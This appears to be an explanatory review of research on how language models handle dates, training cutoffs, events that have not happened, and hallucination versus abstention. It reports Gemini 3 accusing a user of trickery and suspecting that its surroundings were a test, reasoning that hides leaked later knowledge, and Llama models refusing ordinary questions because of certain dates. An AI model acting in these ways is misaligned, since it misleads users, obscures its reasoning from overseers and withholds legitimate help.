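One question required Llama 3.2 3B to solve x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic where 2 counts as 0. With 10 February 2025 in the prompt, it calculated that 1² + 1 = 2 but answered that there was no solution. With 12 February, it correctly answered x = 1. The date is irrelevant to the algebra, so this looks like noise, where a tiny change to the input changes the answer because two answers were almost equally likely. No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant drop in any model's accuracy compared with its baseline date. But these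 tests don't cover current events, so they can't show how often a new date changes a model's answer from "hasn't happened yet" to "has happened".

Dates far from the present had a much larger effect on the two Llama models. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings, from the year 0000 to 9999, for those that changed a model's output most. The search allowed impossible dates such as 31 February.

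| Model | Test | Accuracy with 14 July 2026 | Date found by the search | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Exam knowledge | 69.8% | 25 February 1941 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Following instructions | 67.7% | 28 September 1963 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | 87.5% | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam knowledge | 70.8% | 17 January 3846 | 36.5 |

The Llama models lost most of these points by refusing to answer. Zahran and colleagues read 41 answers that Llama 3.2 3B changed from right to wrong when given dates in 1963, and 25 were refusals. Most of the refusals said little more than "I can't help with that", and six mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. In another case, the model objected that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date because it came before the computer, then answered the question anyway. The objection contained commas, which the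 user had asked the model not to use.

Both Llama templates state a cutoff of December 2023 directly above the date. A model can't have knowledge from 2023 if today is in 1941, and this contradiction may help trigger the refusals. When the researchers changed the cutoff to 1900, Llama 3.2 3B lost no accuracy on the exam questions and only 5.2 points on the instructions. But the exam loss also shrank, to 7.3 points, when they changed the cutoff to 3000, which leaves the contradiction in place. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points when the date was 17 January 3846 and none when it was 14 July of the same year. The other four models also had a cutoff line, and none of them lost accuracy through refusals. Particular date strings seem to trigger refusals in the Llama models, and nobody has explained why.

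Users are unlikely to meet this problem. Even 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a badly configured computer can report, did no more harm than randomly chosen dates. The more practical concern is that testers rarely control or record the date. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards, and none fixed the date by default. They also read 16 conference papers that used models with an automatic date, and none reported the date. An uncontrolled date adds some noise to a maths test, and it may determine which answer is correct when a question is about a recent event.

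### Telling a model that it is earlier

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, tested whether the date a model assumes fully controls its answers, so that a model told it is 2011 would treat 2012 as unknown. They used about 300 disasters, election results and other events from 2007 to 2022 that nobody could have predicted. They told each model to assume a date one week, one month or one year before the event, then asked for the exact day it happened.

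In an invented example, a model reads that today is 4 March 2011 and is then asked, "What was the exact date when a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant?" On 4 March the disaster has not happened yet, so the question contains a false presupposition, and the model should reply that it knows of no such disaster. If it gave the true date, 11 March, the researchers would count that as a leak. They included only events that the model could date correctly under normal conditions.

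| Model | Leaks, 1 week before | 1 month before | 1 year before | With a warning, 1 week before | 1 month before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

The warning told the model not to use information from after the assumed date. It helped GPT-4o and Claude a great deal, but Gemini mostly answered as if there were no assumed date. When the researchers asked Gemini to check its answer and try again if it had leaked later information, the leak rate fell to 20.0% at one week and 3.8% at one year.

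All three models leaked most when the event was only a week away. Liu and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to tell whether an event falls before or after a nearby date. The assumed date could also act as a hint, since it is usually in the same month as the event. The models are from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Reducing leaks doesn't always improve the answers. In another part of the study, GPT-4o had to predict the share prices of seven big technology companies a year after the assumed date. Among prices that the model could recall when asked directly, 87% of its predictions were suspiciously close to the real figure. The warning cut that to 7%, but the average gap between the model's predictions and those of professional analysts rose from about $72 to $491. Much of the improvement therefore came from predictions that no analyst would have made.

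In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) got better results by having the model write a sentence restating its pretended cutoff, or list relevant facts it recalled with their years, before it answered. They tested the two methods separately and together on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They also built a test from 900 historical events that Llama could date correctly. For each event, they set the pretended cutoff zero to nine years earlier and asked Llama whether an event of that name had ever occurred. Llama correctly answered "No" 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction, and 89.5% of the time when it first restated the cutoff and then recalled relevant facts.

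That is a real gain in following instructions, but the right answer is "No" at all ten cutoffs, so a model that denied every event would get full marks. To rule this out, the test would also need events from before the cutoff, for which "No" would be wrong.

Results on the team's other tests varied by model. On questions about outcomes influenced by events after the pretended cutoff, the combined method raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while asking it to think step by step cut the rate to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up later facts that influence the answer. On simpler factual questions, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse with the combined method than with the plain instruction.

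Knowledge can also affect an answer without appearing in it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in forecasts in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest training cutoff, so every model could have learned them in training. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

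They graded each forecast with a Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 45% chance to a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 2025. The ceasefire happened, so the model's score was (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30.

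If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on two equally hard sets of questions. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the sets were about equally hard. Li and colleagues report that the models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, and calculate that the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the sets.

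The study's published numbers are not quite consistent. Its comparison with humans lists the models' gap under the instruction as 0.13, but elsewhere it reports 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six, an average of about 0.07. The 0.11 may be the score without the instruction, which is how one of the study's diagrams labels it. The conclusion still holds, because even 0.07 is roughly six times the human gap.

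A comparison between two models is more convincing. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a later training cutoff, scored 0.136 (lower is better). On questions that came after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. DeepSeek did better only on questions whose outcomes could have been in its training data.

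The models' written reasoning rarely showed the leak. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and had GPT-4o check it, about 98% or 99% of it contained nothing from after the pretended cutoff. In one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing approvals by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that came after the cutoff.

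The three reasoning models had the largest gaps. Li and colleagues think these models' training rewards tidy reasoning that still leads to a remembered answer. But a model that remembers more would also do better on the older questions, and the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Telling a model a different date doesn't change what it knows. Qian and colleagues also found that an earlier date doesn't remove knowledge. A model told that it is 2039 can work out that the 2038 final should be over, but it still has no result to report.

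### Characters who have died

A role can also imply a date. Someone who asks a chatbot to play Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, might expect it to know nothing about later presidents. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked the models who was president of the United States in each year from 30 years before the figure's death to 30 years after it, and also to name presidents by number. Without a role, the models got every question right.

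On questions about the time after the character's death, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-nano abstained on fewer than 3%. Sometimes a model abstained and then answered anyway. Llama, playing Marie Curie, wrote that she didn't know who the 46th president was, then that her husband had told her it was Joe Biden.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the models to output only the answer. Bai and colleagues also accept that some users would want a dead character to discuss the present. But Llama and Claude followed neither approach consistently. Their abstention rates rose gradually over the years around the death, which suggests that the models had no clear boundary, whereas a sharp change in the wrong year would have suggested that they had the wrong date of death.

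The researchers then applied linear probes to Llama. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. When the prompt asked for information about a person, a probe identified whether that person was dead with nearly 100% accuracy. When the prompt told Llama to play the person, accuracy fell to about 85%. Other probes predicted whether the person was alive in a particular year. They were less accurate the closer that year was to the person's death, whether or not Llama was playing a role.

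Role-play also made it harder for a probe to estimate the year a question referred to. The probe's typical error rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years in one model and from 2.2 to 5.4 years in Gemma. When playing a role, both models also gave more wrong answers about presidents. But probes show only that information is present in a readable form, so they can't prove that these weaker signals caused the mistakes.

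A stricter prompt included the character's year of death and an instruction to compare it with the year of the event. For questions about events after the character's death, Llama's abstention rate rose by 75.5 points, to about 94%, and Gemma's rose by 66.1 points. But when they did answer, their accuracy fell by a further 6.5 and 8.1 points, respectively. The same may apply to putting today's date in the prompt, which supplies a missing fact but still leaves the model to compare it with the date of the event.

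### Real events mistaken for inventions

A model that assumes too early a date may reject real events, as ChatGPT did when it denied that Maduro had been captured. The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could use a day before Google released it on 18 November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model denied that the year was 2025 when he told it so.

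Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy tried to prove the date, its replies accused him of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model accepted the date after a Google search. It then apologised and wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

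These news stories all retell one conversation that Karpathy described on X, so they can't show how common the problem was. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) adds that other users replied with similar experiences, including arguments with chatbots about who held political office.

Gemini's training data may explain why it treats news from after its cutoff as fiction. People wrote all of that text before the cutoff, so any page that described a later year was a plan, a forecast, a work of fiction or a mistake. A model that has learned this pattern might well apply it to a real news report from the following year.

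A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard it can be to correct. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the year is really 2025, and then sees a news article that is ten times as likely to appear if the year is real as if someone is faking it. The odds become

(1/99) × 10 = 10/99,

which is a probability of about 9%. Three independent articles of the same strength would bring it to about 91%. But if the model suspects that one user has forged all three, the second and third add very little. Search results can help because they don't come from the user.

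Even search results can't settle the date for a model that suspects its whole environment is a test. A good simulation of 2025 would contain the same articles as the real 2025, so the factor of ten drops to about one, and no amount of such evidence changes the odds.

Gemini 3 provides some informal evidence of this. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro often concluded in ordinary use that it was being tested and that everything around it was fabricated. The post relies on the lightly summarised reasoning that Google shows to users. It also reports that the model could reproduce a code that test makers put in their files so that developers can keep those files out of training data. If Google trained the model on many tests, new situations might look like tests to it as well, but this is speculation.

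In February 2026, a forum user described similar reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro with search switched on. The model found current news about the American government and considered whether it was satire or part of a simulation, even though its prompt gave the correct date. It still reached a reasonable answer nearly every time, so the main problem was the time it spent on the wrong question. These are one person's examples, and a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

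Developers can add a notice that events may have taken place since training ended. But if they make a model more willing to accept whatever it reads, a user could tell it that the year is 2039 and that Brazil won last year's World Cup, and it might agree.

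## Why a model answers when it could abstain

A model asked who won the 2038 World Cup can reply "That final hasn't taken place yet" as easily as "Brazil". Both replies are short and use common words. Researchers have offered several explanations for why models name a winner anyway, and more than one could be true.

### The shape of an answer

A model has usually learned what kind of answer fits a question, even if it hasn't learned the answer itself. "Who won?", for example, calls for the name of a team. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a small test of this from May 2025. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their own team, Adam Kalai, as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each reply was a real date in the requested format,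 but the model did not follow the instruction to answer only if it knew.

The same four researchers later published a revised version of their argument in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In a similar test, they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match.

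A question can also supply false content. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) gives the example of a prompt with a statement that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo, followed by a question about how this influenced his philosophy. A model may respond with a fluent account of telescopes and cosmology, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. The same model often gives the correct dates when asked directly when each man lived. Ackermann and Emanuilov give no figures for how often this happens, and they concede that the best current models are less likely to accept the false premise in this prompt. But the example is consistent with the date experiments, in which a model could have the facts it needed and still not use them.

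A recurring series makes invention easier still. Only eight countries have won the men's World Cup, so a model has a short list of plausible winners. The question of who chaired the 2017 Tromsø summit calls for a person's name but suggests no candidates. If having candidates matters, models should invent World Cup winners more readily than summit chairs. However, the year in the 2038 World Cup question is also a clue that the event has not happened yet, and the summit question has no such clue.

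A familiar name may also make a model less likely to abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traced some hallucinations to misfires in the parts of a model that recognise people and things. If familiarity does have this effect, non-events in famous series should be especially risky, because "World Cup" is very familiar and only the year is new. One could test this by asking about the 2038 World Cup and about a 2038 tournament with a made-up name. The year is the same in both questions, so a difference in the number of invented winners would have to come from the name or from what the model associates with it.

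### Guesses left over from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the first stage of training, would lead a model to produce false statements even if every page in the training data were true.

They compare writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be turned into a sorter by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

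rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − two corrections.

The first correction is the number of valid answers divided by the number of false ones. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second correction depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. It should also be small, because pretraining pushes a model towards good calibration.

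Sorting is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as with spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. To estimate how many it has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays don't appear there at all. A calibrated model would have to guess those dates and would nearly always be wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training data mentions most of them many times.

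The winner of the 2038 final, like the birthday of someone the training data never mentions, can't be learned from that data. But the proof assumes that people ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data, which probably contains very few questions about who won a match more than a decade in the future. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists such a mismatch as a separate source of error. Its example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which looks like an ordinary question about weights. Similarly, "Who won the 2038 final?" differs only in the year from thousands of questions with known answers.

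### What a guess is worth

Later training is supposed to correct such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully succeed because developers judge models by tests that give no credit for abstaining.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away k points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

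points from answering. This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, only if

p > k / (1 + k).

With k = 0, the threshold is 0, so any answer with a chance of being right is worth giving. With k = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

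Suppose a model has no search and its training data ends in 2025, and someone asks it who won the 2026 World Cup. The model assigns a 50% chance that the final has been played, and a 16% chance that France won if it has. The answer "France" therefore has an 8% chance of being right.

| Reply | Chance of being right | Expected score, k = 0 | Expected score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France won." | 8% | 0.08 | −2.68 |
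| "Nobody has won yet." | 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| "I don't know." | Not graded | 0 | 0 |

If the test treats the second reply as an abstention, the reply scores 0, and "France" is the best choice when there is no penalty. If the test accepts the reply as a possible correct answer, it beats "France" even with no penalty. With a penalty of 3, "I don't know" is best.

No country can be the right answer for the 2038 final, so k = 0. A test that gives no credit for "nobody yet" scores every reply the same, and a test that accepts it as correct scores it above any guess, so the model gains nothing by guessing on either test. Grading can therefore explain invented winners only indirectly. Most test questions have answers, so a model that learns to always name something will score well on them, and it may then also name something when asked about an event that has not happened.

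The tests do have this bias. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten popular ones, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine mark each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

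On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got over three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but a ranking by accuracy still puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each error lost a point, o4-mini's average score would have been below −0.5, worse than if it had never answered.

Kalai and colleagues also used SimpleQA to test whether such scoring discourages a simple safeguard. They had a model answer each question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The shares below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

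| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. When each error carried a penalty of 1, all four models scored better with the check.

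The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, without the check. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, while the other two improved less. So these models can hold back to some extent when told that errors lose points. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but with stated penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

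This is good evidence that common tests favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause models to guess, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules. They argue, plausibly, that test scores influence a developer's choice of data and methods throughout development. SimpleQA's questions have answers, so the experiment doesn't show how a penalty would affect replies to questions about events that haven't happened.

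### Whether training can remove the problem

OpenAI argues on its web page about *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that this is a misunderstanding of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and that the design leads to hallucination whatever the incentives.

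They start from the fact that a transformer always produces a next token and cannot withhold one. They say its probabilities reflect how well a continuation fits patterns in text, and a common pattern may be false. The model therefore cannot detect when it lacks the facts to answer. Training can make it write "I don't know", but only as another phrase that certain prompts trigger. They conclude that only a system outside the model can reliably stop it from making things up.

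The first step is true but does little to support their argument, because a model also produces tokens when it abstains. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced tokens when it refused nearly all of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about the latest news.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also claim that a model has no basis for deciding when to abstain. If so, a model's statements about what it knows should be unrelated to whether its answers are correct. But in Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 was right far more often when it claimed to know a fact than when it didn't. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that GPT-5 had learned which topics and years usually go with "I don't know", without any access to its own knowledge, and the evidence doesn't rule that out.

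A crude pattern might be enough for some events that have not happened, though. A model that declined to name the winner of anything dated 2038 would be right every time until then, even if it didn't understand why. The Tromsø summit is harder because neither its date nor its wording shows that it was invented. A model would need to distinguish an invented meeting from a real one that left few traces, and the objection is stronger here.

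Ackermann and Emanuilov propose a Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks a proposed answer against a structured store of facts and forces an abstention if the answer fails. They report that it abstained with perfect precision and blocked every false answer in their tests. These results show that an outside check can work, but they don't rule out training as a solution. The check also depends on what the store contains. It should block an invented chair of the Tromsø summit, but it would also block the name of the real chair of a real summit missing from the store.

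OpenAI's argument that hallucination is avoidable has a similar weakness. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* tries to prove the point by describing a system that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, but it is closer to a Licensing Oracle than to ChatGPT. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that, under broad assumptions, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or be unable to produce some valid ones.

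The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both expect a model that has only been pretrained to make things up. Kalai and colleagues think that better scoring would make later training more effective, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives can reduce guessing. They disagree about whether anything inside the model distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't, and researchers can measure this.

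### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues looked for such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They read each model's preference just before it wrote the first token of its reply. At that point, the model has given every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ(x) = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token,

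where x is the prompt. The researchers listed 17 abstaining tokens, including "Unfortunately", "Unknown", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). Every other token counts as an answering one. A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering, and a negative margin means that it leans towards abstaining.

To get from scores to probabilities, a model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The total cancels out when we compare two tokens, so

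P(best answering token) / P(best abstaining token) = e^Δ.

For one unanswerable question from KUQ, the set of questions with unknown answers, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Its best answering token was therefore about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as its best abstaining token. The models in this study always chose the most probable token, so Qwen would also have answered with a margin of 0.1.

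The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ tests what a model can answer without a supplied text. SQuAD 2.0 pairs short passages with questions, some of which can't be answered from the passage. MuSiQue requires a model to combine information from several documents, and its unanswerable questions are missing one of the documents needed.

The margin did help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A useless signal would score 0.5. The average across the ten models and three datasets was 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. This counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer has no information on which to base the decision to answer or abstain. Even so, the margin favoured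 answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

On KUQ alone, the AUROC averaged 0.79, and the models leaned towards answering a third of the unanswerable questions. Gemma 3 4B did so for 53% of them and Qwen 3.5 9B for 19%, but Qwen also leaned towards abstaining on 49% of the answerable questions.

This measure can miss a good reply to a question about a non-event. The best reply to a question about the 2038 final might begin "The 2038 final has not taken place", but "The" isn't one of the 17 abstaining tokens. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a longer list that counted "The" if the next few words expressed uncertainty, their main results about the models' internals barely changed. They also found that the margin agreed with the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases. But they classified the full replies by looking for typical abstention phrases, so a reply that corrects the question without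 such a phrase could still count as an answer.

Their two case studies show how this can happen. One uses a passage about a Scottish election in which many leading Labour politicians lost their seats. When asked whose key figures *returned* to parliament, Ministral 3 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." They count this as a failure to abstain, although the model corrected the false presupposition. The other is a KUQ question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B said yes, as many doctors might. Neither reply is like naming the winner of a World Cup that has not been played.

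### Which parts push towards an answer

A transformer processes a prompt in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates its final scores. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of contributions from individual parts, so Nguyen and colleagues could study each part separately.

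They fitted every candidate part with an adjustable gate and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. Gates on parts that didn't matter followed the push. The parts whose gates resisted made up what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's parts. They labelled each part of the circuit as promoting either commitment (answering) or abstention.

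In all ten models, the commitment parts outnumbered the abstention parts over the first 60% of the layers. Even when the model eventually abstained, the running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then dropped sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% and fell too late to change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early parts build up a push towards answering that later parts often fail to reverse.

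The effects of strengthening each set of parts fit this account. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention parts by up to three, wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, while unnecessary abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment parts had the opposite effect.

When the commitment parts were removed, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%, although the removal should have made them abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that these parts help the model separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

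The labels may be part of the problem, because they depend on which kind of question a part contributes more to, not on whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. In the researchers' example, a part that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is labelled "abstention-promoting", even though it pushes towards answering both times. The circuit clearly affects whether a model answers, but it is less certain that an early push is followed by a late correction. All ten models had further training after pretraining, so the study can't show which stage produced the circuit.

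### Using the signal to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network for each model to predict from the circuit's contributions whether the model should answer. They trained it on half the questions and tested it on the other half. Its predictions were correct 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone.

The table shows how the results changed on each dataset, averaged over the ten models. The two error rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall because the test half contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

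| Dataset | Correct decisions, margin alone → trained network | Unanswerable questions it would answer | Answerable questions it would decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% → 92.3% | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% → 74.5% | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 70.4% → 77.4% | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

Most of the overall gain came from answering questions that the model would have declined unnecessarily. On MuSiQue, the trained network more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that would get an answer. It greatly reduced that share only on KUQ, which is the closest of the three datasets to questions about events that have not happened.

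The network could have learned something about how KUQ's questions are written, since the unknown and answerable ones came from different sources and may differ in style even when they sound alike. Nguyen and colleagues also applied their method to SelfAware, another set that includes questions without definite answers, without retraining the network on it. Accuracy rose from 67% to 76% on average across models that included two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The network had evidently learned something that carries over to new questions, but the gain was less than half as large as on KUQ.

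The word "will" may be common in KUQ's questions about the future. A network that reacted to that word wouldn't be helped by it on "Who won the 2038 World Cup final?", which doesn't contain it. The published results don't separate the future questions from KUQ's other categories.

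## How abstention on future and recent events is tested

A sound test of whether a model recognises events that haven't happened keeps the wording of the questions the same and changes only whether the event has happened. Otherwise, the model could identify those events from a word such as "will".

### Choosing the events

Questions about the distant future are the easiest to write and stay usable for years, but those about recent news stop being usable once a newer model has learned the answers.

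Questions about the events that Zheng and colleagues invented for 2030 to 2035 will stay unanswerable for longer. They gave language models structured records of real events from Wikidata, a public database, and had them generate new ones in the same form. People then checked that the results made sense, for example that tournament brackets worked and that no two disasters struck the same place at the same time, and edited about 35% of the entries. A tester could measure abstention by asking about these events without supplying the facts.

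A model's stated cutoff is a poor guide to which real events it knows about, so the tester has to check each event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a simple way to find events that a language model knows nothing about. For each of 20 candidates, the researchers asked their model what year the event took place, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, and which specific facts it could recall. They kept only eight, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, for which the model offered no facts and rated its confidence at 1 out of 5.

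This check relies on the model's own report, and GPT-5 often picked the right figure after answering that it had no knowledge of it, so a careful tester would also ask for the answer. Claims about an unknown event can still be familiar. In the same study, the model had no basis for judging 55–63% of the false claims about the Olympics, the bridge and two other events. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, the share was only 17%, because conspiracy theories about the forum are older than the model's cutoff.

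The tester should also remove questions whose answers are already scheduled. FIFA has already chosen Saudi Arabia to host the 2034 World Cup, so a model that declines to name the host has made a mistake. Yes-or-no questions can hide invented answers. A model can truthfully answer "No" to "Did Brazil win the 2038 final?" and still name Argentina when asked the open question of who won.

The instructions have to allow abstention. Pęzik and colleagues, for example, told models to write "I don't know". If a prompt allows only a name as an answer, a model may invent one when it otherwise wouldn't. But warning models about invented events makes the test easier than ordinary use, where nobody gives such a warning. Running the questions with and without the warning would show how much it matters.

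### Why the test needs real events

Suppose three models take a test that pairs ten questions about events that have not happened with ten about events that have. For example, "Who won the 2038 World Cup final?" is paired with "Who won the 2018 World Cup final?"

| Model | Non-events declined | Non-events given an invented answer | Real events answered correctly | Real events answered wrongly | Real events declined |
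|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Always answers | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Selective | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Without the real events, the model that always declines has a perfect score and beats the selective one, although it is no use to anybody. A better measure is

separation = share of non-events declined − share of real events declined.

The model that always declines scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the model that always answers scores 0 − 0 = 0, because neither responds differently to the two kinds of event. The selective model scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

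Some published tests omit questions that the model is supposed to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test that gave 100 questions with no supporting evidence to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Any reply other than an abstention counted as a hallucination, so even a correct answer from memory would have counted as one. The paper acknowledges that this measures whether a system enforces abstention, not whether its answers are accurate.

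Training can produce a model that always declines. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to navigate mazes. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to a safe square and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. Every maze had a solution, but with two standard training methods, the network soon retreated every time. Retreating scores higher on average whenever the chance of success is below 40%, as it may be early in training. Once the network almost always retreats, it rarely heads for the goal, so it gets almost no signal that would push it back towards doing so.

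One of those methods had the same effect on a language model learning to abstain on mathematics problems. The result would look perfect if judged by errors alone, so Arora and colleagues report both successes and errors. With a revised training method, their most cautious model cut its error rate on problems from the AIME mathematics contest from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

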